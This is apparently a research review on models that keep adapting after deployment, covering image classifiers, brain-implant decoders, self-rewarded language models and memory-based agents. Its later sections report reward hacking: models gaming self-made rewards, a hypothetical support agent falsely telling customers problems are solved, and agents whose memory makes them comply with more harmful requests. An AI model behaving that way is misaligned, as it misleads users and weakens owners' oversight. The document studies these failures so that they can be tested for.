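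Comparing the adapted model with the source model takes fewer labels when both classify the same pictures. Suppose they disagree on 20% of pictures. Only the adapted model is right on 6% of all pictures, only the source model is right on 8%, and both are wrong on the other 6%. The adapted model is then two points less accurate. Detecting that gap at two standard errors takes about 1,400 randomly chosen labelled pictures, compared with about 4,800 per model if each had a separate sample and accuracies were near 60%. Pictures on which the models agree can't favour either one, so the owner can label a random sample of the disagreements alone, which reduces the number to about 280.

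That is a realistic number for some deployments. Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026), in *WISE-ATTA*, study adaptation with at most one label for every two batches. For a camera taking one picture a second, that would be up to about 675 labels a day. But they use the labels to train the model, and they don't choose the images at random. From batches with many confident predictions, they pick the image where the model's prediction differs most from that of a running average of the model. Accuracy on those images therefore doesn't estimate accuracy on the whole stream. To estimate that, an owner with the same number of labels would have to use some of them on a random sample and keep that sample out of training.

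With daily checks, the two-standard-error rule would eventually give a false alarm, because each check is another chance for one. A confidence sequence for the difference between the two models would solve this. It would need more than 280 labels, but with real labels the check would no longer depend on the assumption about uncertain and confident answers.

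## Evidence from real environments and months of use

Almost all the failures described so far occurred on computer-generated corruptions, usually at the highest severity, or on pictures repeated many times. These tests might exaggerate the danger, because a camera on a real road records mostly ordinary weather and never records the same hour twice. They can also exaggerate the benefit, because a source model does so badly on severe corruption that almost any adjustment helps, whereas on ordinary pictures it has much more accuracy to lose.

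### Driving data

*AR-TTA* (Sójka, Twardowski and colleagues, 2023) tested the leading methods of the time on two streams of driving pictures, treating each vehicle or other road object as a separate image to classify. CLAD-C has 17,092 real day and night images in chronological order. SHIFT-C has 380,667 images from a driving simulator and passes through 14 combinations of weather and time of day. With batches of 10, these streams give about 1,700 and 38,000 updates. The table compares accuracy (%) on the two streams with accuracy on a short ImageNet-C test.

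| Method | ImageNet-C | CLAD-C | SHIFT-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.1 | 81.3 | 93.5 |
| Fresh statistics, no learning | 26.9 | 71.1 | 85.1 |
| Tent | 29.2 | 71.5 | 82.7 |
| EATA | 31.5 | 71.1 | 85.1 |
| CoTTA | 15.5 | 72.6 | 77.4 |
| AR-TTA | 32.0 | 83.7 | 94.8 |

Tent and EATA beat the source model by more than ten points on ImageNet-C but fall about ten points below it on CLAD-C, which is real driving data. Most of that loss appears in the first batch rather than building up slowly, because normalisation statistics computed from ten related images are poor. Using those statistics without any learning loses ten points on CLAD-C. Tent, EATA and CoTTA all finish within two points of that result, so their 1,700 updates did little good or harm. A short test on real driving data would have shown this problem.

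The average also doesn't show that CoTTA was slightly more accurate than the source model at night (72.9% against 71.2%) but much less accurate by day (72.4% against 86.6%).

Slow failure does appear on SHIFT-C, which is more than 20 times as long. Fog occurs three times in that stream, so it gives a rough before-and-after comparison:

| Condition | Source model | Fresh statistics | Tent | CoTTA |
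|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog by day (4th of 14) | 92.5 | 86.2 | 84.6 | 80.5 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk (9th) | 91.5 | 84.8 | 80.2 | 74.9 |
| Fog at night (14th) | 90.7 | 83.5 | 77.6 | 66.2 |

Darkness makes the task harder, but the fresh-statistics column controls for that, and it fell by fewer than three points. Over the same period, CoTTA went from 6 points behind fresh statistics to 17 points behind. Its average accuracy per class over the whole stream was 47.2%, compared with 69.9% for fresh statistics, so the less common classes suffered most. Sójka and colleagues had tuned each method's learning rate on these benchmarks, so careless settings don't explain the decline.

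The paper's own method, AR-TTA, blends the source model's stored statistics with those of each batch. It also keeps 2,000 labelled training images, which it mixes with the new ones during learning. On CLAD-C the method does as well without the stored images, so the blending accounts for the whole gain. On SHIFT-C it scores 92.4% without them, just below the source model, and 94.8% with them. RMT, a teacher-student method that can draw on the entire training set, scores about 92% on SHIFT-C without that set and 95.9% with it. On SHIFT-C, the longer stream, these two methods beat the source model only when they had access to some correct labels.

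*ContinualDrive* (2026), a later driving study, tests successive updates to learned planners, which choose a car's path. When the updates could change all of one planner's weights, its score in simulated driving fell by 0.217 at the first update, 93% of the total loss. Meanwhile, its average error in predicting the path over eight seconds appeared to fall by 0.47 metres, although the uncertainty range just included no change. A developer who checked only the prediction error could have released an update that made the planner drive worse.

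*CD-Buffer* (2026) reports that some existing adaptation methods for object detectors do fairly well in moderate rain but deteriorate in dense fog, while another handles severe conditions but deteriorates in moderate ones.

### Natural pictures, repeated

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* tests repetition with and without artificial corruption. Nine adapting methods, using batches of 64, went through each of four datasets 20 times. They ended below the source model in 4 of 18 cases on ImageNet-R and DomainNet, which have no artificial corruption, and in 5 of 18 on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which do. Methods therefore failed about as often without the corruption as with it. On CCC, which doesn't repeat a fixed sequence, six of the nine failed.

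Individual methods varied widely. On DomainNet, where the source model scored 54.7%, Tent averaged 18.4% and EATA 61.9%.

Adaptation can help on natural data. In *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts*, Turnbull, Grover and colleagues (2026) moved models between collections of face photographs gathered and labelled in different ways, and found gains of up to 11.34%. Entropy-based methods such as Tent did best when the new collection was clean.

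None of these image streams is both real and long without repetition. The objection therefore still has some force for slow failure in particular, where the best evidence from driving comes from a simulator.

### Six months of true labels

Adaptation can fail even when a model trains on correct labels instead of pseudo-labels, as Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) show in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*. They assembled at least six months of records from each of 546 camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing wildlife, and divided each camera's records into intervals of about 30 days. After each interval, they trained BioCLIP 2, a species-recognition model, on the true labels from all the intervals so far and tested it on the next one.

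On 20 representative traps, ordinary training lowered average accuracy from 75.8% to 53.2%, and the updated model did worse than the original on every trap. The score gives each species equal weight, but the two most common species supply about 71% of the pictures at a typical trap, so the model learned to favour them. Changing conditions weren't the only cause, because even a model trained on labelled pictures from the whole period did worse than the original at 214 of the 546 traps.

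A better training recipe raised the average on the 20 traps to 82.2%. The recipe changes only a small set of added weights and uses a loss that compensates for rare species. The updated model still did worse than the original on five of the 20 traps.

In this case a short test could have been too pessimistic. Jeon and colleagues took eight camera traps with more than a year of pictures and stopped the updates at different points. The original model scored 76.2% on later pictures. A model updated on the first quarter of the intervals scored 73.1%, and one updated on the first three-quarters scored 82.7%. The comparison is loose because each version was tested only on the intervals still to come. The researchers also tried to predict from the model's confidence whether the next update would help, but their predictions were about as accurate as guessing.

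### A handwriting decoder that retrained itself for 403 days

The clearest case of lasting adaptation comes from a brain implant. *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Fan, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) reports on one man, T5, who has a spinal cord injury. He imagined writing by hand while electrodes in his motor cortex recorded nearby neurons, and a neural network, the decoder, turned the recordings into letters. The recordings change over days and weeks as the electrodes move or degrade and the neurons change, so a fixed decoder gradually becomes outdated. Users normally have to stop and copy known sentences to recalibrate it.

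The system that Fan and colleagues built recalibrates itself after each sentence:

1. The decoder converts the neural activity into probabilities for each letter.
2. Language models turn these into the most plausible sentence, which corrects many of the decoder's mistakes.
3. The decoder trains to produce the corrected sentence from the same neural activity, with examples from earlier days mixed in.
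4. Training stops once the loss falls below a set level, after about nine seconds on average.

T5 used the system in 15 sessions over 403 days. In each one, he copied some sentences with a frozen decoder and others with the recalibrating one. The frozen decoder got 26.51% of words wrong. The recalibrating one got 6.16% wrong, and its accuracy showed no sign of a long-term decline.

Tests on the recorded data suggest why self-recalibration worked. When the decoder learned from its own raw output, without the language model, it got 19.22% of letters wrong, compared with 4.80% for the full system. A method that only realigned the new neural recordings with the old ones had a word error rate of 23.03%, almost the same as with no recalibration (23.15%). With the true sentences as labels, the word error rate was 2.05%, compared with 3.68% for the self-recalibrating system.

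The language model doesn't learn from the decoder, so its vocabulary stays the same even if the decoder starts to confuse two letters. This breaks the feedback loop between a student and its teacher. But the language model can also make mistakes, because it favours likely sentences over what the user meant. If it kept replacing an unusual surname with a common one, the decoder would train on the wrong name each time. When Fan and colleagues added wrong letters to the labels, the decoder's error rose almost in proportion.

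The study covers a long period but includes few updates. T5 wrote about 58 sentences per session, fewer than 900 in total, and the frozen decoder handled some of those. A roadside camera that takes one picture a second collects 900 pictures in 15 minutes. Fan and colleagues expect frequent use to keep the changes between sessions small and the labels accurate, so the system could work indefinitely. But daily use would also mean many more updates, which their monthly sessions couldn't test.

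### Steering as a source of correction

A later study of cursor control resembles the long image tests more closely. *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* (Wilson, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways to recalibrate without labels. Distribution matching transforms new neural recordings to resemble old ones. Target inference guesses the user's intended target from the cursor's path, then retrains the decoder as if the guess were correct.

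After a single recalibration, target inference and distribution matching each reached roughly 90% of the performance of recalibration with known targets. The researchers then simulated 60 days of use, with each day's recalibration building on the last. By the end, a user took 1.50 seconds to reach a target with target inference, about the same as with known targets (1.54 seconds). With distribution matching, it took about twice as long, and the cursor was uncontrollable in some sessions. With a fixed decoder, it took 9.57 seconds.

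Wilson and colleagues also let a decoder accumulate a large error before applying each method. More data helped distribution matching avoid new errors but didn't remove the old ones, while target inference reduced the error to far below its starting point. They attribute this reduction to the user, who sees the cursor drift off course and steers it back. The corrected path contains information about the target that the decoder didn't supply. On old recordings, where the user could no longer react, target inference failed on large changes, as the other methods did.

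In a 28-day trial with a real user, target inference again gave the best cursor control. The fixed decoder partly recovered, improving from 6.83 seconds per target on day 14 to 3.61 on day 28, probably because the neural activity had moved back towards its earlier pattern. A comparison on day 14 alone would have overstated the long-term loss of performance from not updating the decoder.

The trial doesn't independently replicate Fan and colleagues' result, because the participant was again T5. The largest record comes from a different man, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he used a speech decoder at home on 444 of 653 days, producing 183,060 sentences over more than 3,800 hours. He rated 92% of those sentences as at least mostly correct, including the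 ones he had corrected himself. In tests with prompted sentences, word accuracy exceeded 99%.

The speech decoder kept adjusting during its 653 days of use, but with supervision. Its training data included prompted sentences and sentences the user had confirmed as correct. Until day 600, the team also trained the decoder offline before each session on all the data collected so far. Fine-tuning within a session then lasted at most 500 batches. The system held back about a third of the new sentences and kept an update only if it improved performance on them. The man's neural signals were also fairly stable over 18 months, so a fixed decoder might have lasted longer for him than for T5.

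### Correction from outside the model

| System | Outside correction during adaptation | Length | Against the fixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent and CoTTA, SHIFT-C | None | 38,000 updates | Worse |
| AR-TTA, SHIFT-C | Labelled training images | 38,000 updates | Better |
| AR-TTA without stored images, CLAD-C | None | 1,700 updates | Better |
| Camera traps, ordinary training | True labels | Six months or more | Worse |
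| Camera traps, improved training | True labels | Six months or more | Better on average |
| Handwriting decoder | Language model | 403 days, under 900 sentences | Better |
| Cursor decoder | The user's steering | 28 days | Better |

The camera trap results show that outside correction isn't enough by itself. A short stream may not need it, and it seems to matter most when errors have time to accumulate.

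The rows also differ in how much room there was for improvement, which could explain some of the pattern. T5's fixed decoder got a quarter of words wrong, while the source model on SHIFT-C was already right 93.5% of the time. The comparisons within each study are therefore more informative. Recalibrating without the language model left four times as many wrong letters in T5's writing as recalibrating with it, and distribution matching fell behind target inference in the same simulated brain. The methods in each comparison had the same room for improvement, so the source of the correction better explains the difference between them.

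A signal from outside a fixed model can also help its owner decide when to recalibrate it. *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* reports on two people who used fixed cursor decoders for 142 and 28 days. Changes in their neural recordings correlated with changes in cursor performance at 0.93 and 0.72. The recordings are a useful signal here because the decoders stayed the same, whereas an adapting model can get worse even when its inputs don't change, as RoTTA did.

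### Who reports a failure

Long field records are scarce. Fan and colleagues described their study as the longest demonstration of a stable implant decoder in a human. All four implant studies recruited from the same clinical trial, BrainGate2, and each had only one or two participants. Studies this small can show that lasting adaptation is possible, but not how often it happens.

Publication could also bias the evidence. A team whose decoder deteriorated in the second month would probably repair it or switch adaptation off, and might never write up the failed version. Companies have even less reason to publish the logs of a product that got worse. Benchmark papers can instead overstate failure, because a new method looks more useful when the old ones collapse. AR-TTA's comparison exposed a real weakness in earlier methods, but it also served to promote its own. Neither kind of paper reports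 the share of all deployed adapting systems that ended up worse than the model they started from, which is the figure an owner would most like to know.

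## Language models and agents that learn from their own output

A deployed language model can change in two ways. An optimiser can update its weights, as in an adapting image classifier, or the weights can stay fixed while the surrounding software stores notes and past solutions and adds some of them to later inputs. The second method suits agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps, often with tools such as a web browser. *Harness-Model Collaboration for Long-Horizon Continual Learning* (2026) combines both methods by storing new strategies in memory immediately and using selected records of past work to update the weights at longer intervals.

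Updating a model's weights from unlabelled use is still mostly a research topic. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes fixing a model's parameters before deployment as the usual practice. The experiments mostly use mathematics problems, because researchers can hide the correct answers from the model and still use them to measure its accuracy.

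### Learning from a majority vote

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a reward scores them, and an optimiser makes the better-scoring ones more likely. For a mathematics problem, the reward normally depends on the correct answer. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replaced the correct answer with a vote. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, works like this:

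1. The model writes many solutions to an unlabelled problem, 64 in the main experiments, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and takes the most common one as correct.
3. Each solution gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the majority and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The optimiser compares each reward with the group's average. It makes solutions above the average more likely and those below it less likely.
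5. The changed model votes on the next problems.

The majority answer is a pseudo-label, and the model that supplies it changes with every update. There isn't even a slow-moving teacher in between.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already trained heavily on mathematics, accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the 500 problems of MATH-500. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. In mathematics, the trained model's answers were more accurate on average than a vote among 64 answers from the original model, so it had learned more than to copy the original votes.

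Zuo and colleagues started each of these runs from the original model and trained on one benchmark at a time, with 80 passes through AIME 2024 and 10 through MATH-500. This resembles restarting Tent for each corruption, the protocol that hid its long-run failure. Maharana and colleagues similarly criticize test-time reinforcement learning methods in general for assuming a single domain, when a deployed model may get mathematics, then programming, then science. Zuo and colleagues found that training on one benchmark improved accuracy on the others, so a single change of subject wasn't harmful, but they left continuous streams to future work.

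### When the majority is wrong

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 7. Ten solutions give 12 four times, 7 three times, and 9, 15 and 20 once each. 12 wins the vote, so the four solutions that gave it get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, though the three that gave 7 were correct. The update compares each reward with the average of 0.4, so it makes 12 more likely and pushes down each solution that gave 7 as strongly as those that gave 9, 15 or 20.

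Only three of the ten rewards are right in this example, but a higher proportion are right when the wrong answers vary more. If three of 20 solutions give the same wrong answer and win the vote, one gives the correct answer, and the other 16 each give a different wrong answer, then 16 of the 20 rewards are right. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". On AIME 2024, the vote initially picked the correct answer for 37% of problems, yet 92% of the rewards were right.

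The 92% makes the training signal look better than it is. Whenever the vote is wrong, every solution that the update reinforces is wrong too, and the correct rewards all consist of zeros for other wrong answers. The protection also wears off. When the vote is wrong, the share of correct rewards is

1 − (share giving the majority answer) − (share giving the correct answer),

which falls to zero once every solution gives the same wrong answer.

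*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calculates how fast agreement can grow. Training to the optimum on one vote multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β sets the penalty for moving away from the current model. A single update raises the odds by less. If each update multiplied them by 1.5, the wrong answer 12 would go from 40% of solutions to 50%, 60% and then 69%. Under the paper's assumptions, chiefly that the majority answer never changes, the probability of that answer approaches 100% whether or not it is correct.

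Collecting more votes doesn't solve this. Wang and colleagues distinguish between errors that occur because a small sample misses the model's most common answer and errors that occur because the most common answer is itself wrong. Extra samples reduce only the first kind. If a model is right 40% of the time on a problem with two possible answers, the majority is correct in about 12% of votes with 33 samples and 2% of votes with 101. Their method makes updates more cautious when the votes are split, and it matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 tests. But it still treats a large wrong majority as reliable, and they acknowledge that such errors generally can't be identified without outside information.

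### Why wrong votes can still improve a model

Training a model on its own majority-vote answers to some problems can also improve its answers to others. After Zuo and colleagues trained a model this way on MATH-500, even the accuracy of its 64-way vote had risen, from 66.4% to 85.2%. This could not have happened if training on each problem affected only that problem, because the model would have learned only to repeat the answers that had already won the vote.

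Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute this to all problems sharing the same weights. They found that at ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own contribution to an update caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the rest of the batch caused almost all of it. In one batch of 256 problems, the vote was wrong on 76, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those.

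Wrong votes do little damage when they push the weights in unrelated directions. If 76 errors each push by one unit, their total is about 9 units when the directions are unrelated and 76 when they are all the same. The useful part of the update has a shared direction, so it grows faster than the total error as the batch gets larger. Wilson and colleagues tested this by reversing correct rewards. Reversing a random share ε multiplies the length of the expected update by 1 − 2ε but doesn't change its direction, and in their tests the direction survived random reversals of up to 30%. It was lost when they reversed the same share using a rule based on solution length.

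A high error rate is therefore less dangerous than a shared error, such as a common misconception. This also helps reconcile two of He and colleagues' experiments, which used a reward for confidence. They trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time. Its preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three, and on the other 22 it only became more certain. But when they trained it separately on each of six problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers, it learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong.

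Wilson and colleagues measured how far the errors aligned at the start of training and after 10 and 20 updates, and found little alignment each time. All three measurements came early in the run, and they don't treat the result as a guarantee. Training with correct answers still produced a better final model than training with voting. They expect voting to fail where errors are shared, or where the same problems recur and their errors accumulate.

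### How long the gains last

In longer runs, accuracy rises and then falls, as it does with image classifiers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition-style problems. For several hundred updates, its accuracy on other tests kept pace with that of a model trained on the correct answers, and it peaked at about double the starting accuracy after 400 to 600 updates. By 1,200 updates the model answered 1 to every problem, so its accuracy must have been below the starting model's on any test with varied answers.

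He and colleagues looked for settings that would prevent this. They tuned five kinds of self-made reward with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a smaller model, and nearly every setting eventually lowered accuracy. The most stable combination they found lasted about 1,000 updates.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, give the clearest figures for models that ended up worse than they began. They based rewards on the model's confidence instead of on votes. One of these rewards, self-certainty, measures how far the model's probabilities for the next word are from an even spread. The table gives percent accuracy on MATH-500 during training with that reward.

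| Model | Start | 20 updates | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |

The first model's accuracy peaked, then fell below its starting level within 60 updates. The second, a version of the same model trained to follow instructions, got worse from the beginning. The last, which had extra training in mathematics, was still improving when its run ended. All four runs stopped at 80 updates, so that model may also have failed in a longer run.

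*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), which introduced self-certainty as a reward, reported better accuracy without collapse, so the outcome evidently depends on the model and the length of the run. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) cites several other reports of early gains followed by decline under such rewards.

Comparing these experiments by number of updates alone exaggerates the differences between them. Zhang and colleagues used 128 problems per update, so 60 updates covered 7,680 problems. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 per update, so 500 updates covered 8,000.

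The choice of test also matters, because tracking only an easier test can hide a decline on a harder one. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B for low entropy at each word, its accuracy after 80 updates had risen from 59.1% to 78.8% on MATH-500 but fallen from 50.0% to 30.8% on the harder AIME 2025. The AIME scores are all multiples of 1/26, so the fall amounts to about five problems and could partly be chance.

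### What the early gains consisted of

Some of the early improvement had little to do with reasoning. In these tests, a final answer counts as wrong unless the model puts it in a marked box. Zhang and colleagues sorted Qwen2.5-3B's responses to about 496 of the MATH-500 problems by answer and format.

| | Start | 20 updates | 40 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and properly boxed | 260 | 288 | 261 |
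| Correct in any format | 291 | 289 | 261 |

After 20 updates the official score had gone up by 28 problems, but the model was solving two fewer. It had learned to finish its responses and box the answer. After 40 updates the official score was back where it started, which an owner might take for no change, although the model was now solving 30 fewer problems. (Zhang and colleagues put the last total at 235, but their own breakdown adds up to 261, and 235 is the number of wrong answers.)

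Image classifiers have no equivalent of this formatting gain. The gain can make a short test misleading because the model can learn the format only once, while its reasoning can keep getting worse.

### What the failed models produced

Each kind of reward has its own shortcut. When a model is rewarded for matching the majority vote, the surest shortcut is to give the same answer to every problem. Shafayat and colleagues' model did this, writing a few unrelated words followed by a boxed 1. In an example from *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained by majority vote reasoned correctly through a problem and then gave 0 as its boxed answer.

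He et al. found other shortcuts that models take when rewarded for confidence. A reward that multiplies the probabilities of all the words in a response favours short responses, because every extra word lowers the product, and the model's answers became too brief. A reward for low average entropy per word favours repetition, because a phrase is easy to predict once the model has written it several times. Self-certainty and majority voting failed more slowly than the other rewards.

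Other failures look like ordinary mistakes. Zhang and colleagues show a model dividing one polynomial by another after 80 updates to lower its entropy. It set up the problem correctly and reached 5x + 7x − 12x − 8x − 5x, which is −13x, but wrote −5x and stopped. Before training, the same model had found the right answer but kept checking it until it ran out of space. Words such as "but", "wait" and "check" became rarer during training, falling from 5.4% to 3.4% of words in one model trained on self-certainty. Less checking probably helped at first, because the model finished more of its responses, and then hurt once it stopped catching its own errors.

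Detecting these failures would require different checks. Under an entropy reward, the model's uncertainty falls as it gets worse. Shafayat and colleagues' failed model instead had high uncertainty about words, which it produced almost at random before giving the same final answer every time.

### Why small problem sets are safer

Repeating a small set of problems can protect a language model from collapse, whereas repeating the same pictures exposed slow failure in RoTTA. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by majority vote for 600 updates on sets of different sizes, always with 32 problems per update. The model stayed stable with 32 or 128 different problems but collapsed with 512 or more, meaning that agreement rose while the rewards became wrong. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did.

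This is partly because a model learning from a vote stops learning from a problem once all its solutions agree. Every reward then equals the group's average, so the problem no longer changes the weights. A model can reach that point on 32 problems by settling on a separate answer to each one. In a large set, it keeps encountering problems on which its answers still disagree, and giving the same answer to everything becomes the easier way to earn the reward.

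He and colleagues suggest that training on small sets also changes the model less overall. They measured how far its output probabilities moved from the original model's, and found that training on 512 problems moved them about twice as far as training on 32. Because this distance differs only twofold between a model that works and one that has failed, a limit on it would be hard to set in advance.

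A stable model can still be wrong about the problems it trained on. In another run, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the original model's vote was nearly always wrong. After 100 updates, the majority answer was wrong on all 32 and stayed wrong, yet accuracy on two other tests improved. If a deployed model's users keep asking the same few questions, those answers matter most to them, and a general test would miss the damage. A test that repeats a small set of problems would also miss the collapse that occurs with a larger, more varied set.

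The starting model also affects how soon training fails. He et al. counted how many updates each of seven models went through before fewer than 1% of its rewards were correct. With settings chosen to speed up failure, the counts ranged from 14 to 195. The models that lasted longest also gained most from ordinary training with correct answers. Checking whether a reward is correct requires the correct answers, although He et al. describe the test as not needing them.

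### Stopping, fixed labels and outside checks

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 174 problems with known answers, and stopped when accuracy on these was highest. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at nearly the same point. This works for a training run that is meant to end, but it prevents further adaptation and requires the owner to have some correct answers.

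A second option is to keep the pseudo-labels fixed. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote on every problem once, then trained on those stored answers. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was about as good as with continually updated votes. This matches the results with frozen teachers in image classifiers. Here too, updating the labels seems to have added more risk than benefit.

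Shafayat and colleagues also tried training only on the easiest third of DAPO. They selected these problems either by the original model's accuracy or, without labels, by how strongly its answers to the same problem agreed. Neither version collapsed in three passes, and accuracy came close to that of a model trained with correct answers on the full set. The three passes took about 1,090 updates, roughly the length of the run that failed on the full set. They note that collapse could still come later.

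Newer methods try to make the votes themselves more reliable:

- *Co-rewarding* also asks the question in different words, so the model can't earn the reward just by being consistent on one wording.
- *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only when agreement is strong, and also uses negative labels to rule answers out.
- *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) takes votes from a population of different models and trains a separate student on the result. It reports sustained gains over long sequences, and on single tasks it improved average accuracy by up to 31.7% relative to the original model.

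*MS-TTRL* (2026) observes that most methods in this field still rely on how often an answer appears. These methods can filter out weak majorities, but a mistake that persists across every wording and every member of the population would pass all three filters.

Language models have an advantage over image classifiers because a program can check some of their output, by running code against tests or verifying a formal proof. A roadside camera has no such way to check whether an object is a truck. These checks don't become less reliable as the model changes. Like the language model in the handwriting decoder, they provide correction from outside the model being adapted.

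He and colleagues tested a weaker version with an arithmetic puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. The model judged its own solutions, which only required evaluating a short expression. After about 200 updates, the share of correct rewards dropped as the model began to exploit its own judge, but it then recovered while true accuracy kept rising. A model trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. A base model without that training succeeded with one wording of the checking instruction and failed with another, so even easy checks can go wrong when the model being trained performs them.

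### Learning through stored experience

An agent with a memory can change its behaviour without an optimiser. After a task, it writes a note recording what it did or a lesson from the task. When a similar task arrives, the software adds some of these notes to the model's input. The agent then acts partly on its own earlier output, and the result may become another note.

Copying mistakes from memory doesn't by itself make them more common. Suppose an agent has ten notes on a subject, one of them wrong. For each new task it retrieves one note at random, follows it and stores a new note with the same content. Averaged over many such agents, the share of wrong notes stays at 10%, but it can drift in any one agent's memory because early random choices affect later ones. In this simple model, about 13% of agents would end up with more than a fifth of their notes wrong.

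The average does rise if the software retrieves wrong notes more often than right ones. Even a small constant advantage would eventually make the wrong notes dominate. This could happen if the software favours notes from highly rated tasks. Suppose a support agent gets better ratings when it tells customers that their problem is solved. The software would retrieve notes recommending this more and more often, whether or not the problems were solved.

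*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports this kind of harm in experiments on agents that accumulate experience. It calls the problem deployment-time reward hacking, in which the agent follows a simple rule from memory because the rule coincided with past success. The researchers tested for it using both notes they had written themselves and full simulated conversations between agents and users. A language model and a human judged whether the final responses were safe.

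They also report that a coding agent became less safe as it accumulated experience. They gave the agent a set of requests for harmful code before it had any memory, then gave it the same requests with strategies distilled from its earlier work in its input. They measured how often it refused and how often the harmful requests succeeded. Safety can decline even if the stored strategies are harmless. Notes on how to complete programming tasks contain many examples of completing a request and perhaps none of declining one, which may make the agent more inclined to comply.

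The decline may be sudden. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent's safety stayed stable until it collapsed at round 60, so a 50-round test would have missed the collapse.

### Undoing the change and noticing the harm

Memory is easier to inspect and undo than a change in weights. An owner can read an agent's notes, but can't read what a classifier has learned from a thousand small updates to γ and β. Deleting the whole memory returns the agent to its original state, as a full reset does. Switching the memory off for some tasks gives a direct comparison with the fixed model. This needs only one set of weights, although running each task twice still doubles the computation.

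Selective deletion is less certain. If the agent wrote five later notes while following a wrong one, deleting the wrong note leaves its influence in the other five. To find those notes, the software would have to record which notes were in the input when the agent wrote each new one. A correct note can also do harm in combination with others, as with the strategies that made a coding agent less likely to refuse, so reading notes one by one won't always reveal the problem.

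An agent that keeps adapting can complete more tasks than its fixed version and still be worse to deploy. Suppose memory raises the number of ordinary tasks an agent completes from 700 to 760 in 1,000 but lowers its refusals of harmful requests from 90 to 60 in 100. The agent now complies with four times as many harmful requests. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, ordinary use will include too few of them to show the change, so the owner would have to send harmful requests on purpose, testing the agent with and without its memory.

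## Designing a test before release

Slow failure, like an agent's unsafe behaviour, is something the owner has to look for on purpose, by simulating months of use before releasing the model. A reasonable protocol for the roadside camera has seven steps:

1. Choose the adaptation method, its settings, the reset schedule and the rule for passing before the first run.
2. Make labelled streams at least twice as long as the longest planned stretch between resets.
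3. Run the source model on the same pictures, along with a version that remeasures the normalisation statistics but learns nothing.
4. Compare the models in successive windows of the stream instead of averaging over the whole run.
5. Repeat the test with different orders, speeds and severities of corruption, and different mixes of classes.
6. Cause a failure deliberately, and check that the alarm goes off and the model returns to its source values.
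7. Report the result together with the number, length and type of runs behind it.

### How long the stream should be

No finite test can cover every update of a model that never resets, but a planned reset limits how many updates the test has to cover. If a model receives one picture a second from a camera, updates once per batch of 64 and resets every week, it makes 9,450 updates between resets, and the test has to cover at least that many.

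The margin allows for streams on which the model fails sooner than it did in testing. Doubling the length is only a rule of thumb, but some margin is necessary. TRIBE, for example, looked nearly stable over 20 visits to CIFAR-10-C but had clearly deteriorated by 40. The owner should run the doubled length without a reset. If the model still beats the source model at the end, the planned reset would have come well before any failure on that stream.

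Such tests take much less time than the deployment they imitate, because the computer doesn't have to wait for pictures to arrive. Lim and colleagues' experiments with ROID took about 0.125 seconds per batch, while the camera needs 64 seconds to collect one. At that speed, a single run would take:

| Reset schedule | Updates between resets | Time for a test of twice that length |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 9,450 | 39 minutes |
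| Every 30 days | 40,500 | 2.8 hours |
| Every year | 492,750 | 34 hours |

A full-length test can take too long for slow methods. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* estimates that MEMO, which adapts to one image at a time, would need 972 hours for a single CCC run. Sójka and colleagues therefore stopped it after 623,000 of the 7.5 million images. They note that single-image methods like MEMO don't accumulate errors, so a longer test would have added little.

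CoTTA normally averages its pseudo-labels over 32 altered copies of each uncertain picture. To save time, one evaluation used a single copy and checked the effect of this shortcut separately. On CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA was more accurate with 32 copies, but it collapsed either way. An owner who simplifies a method for testing needs a similar check, because the simplified version may behave differently from the one being released.

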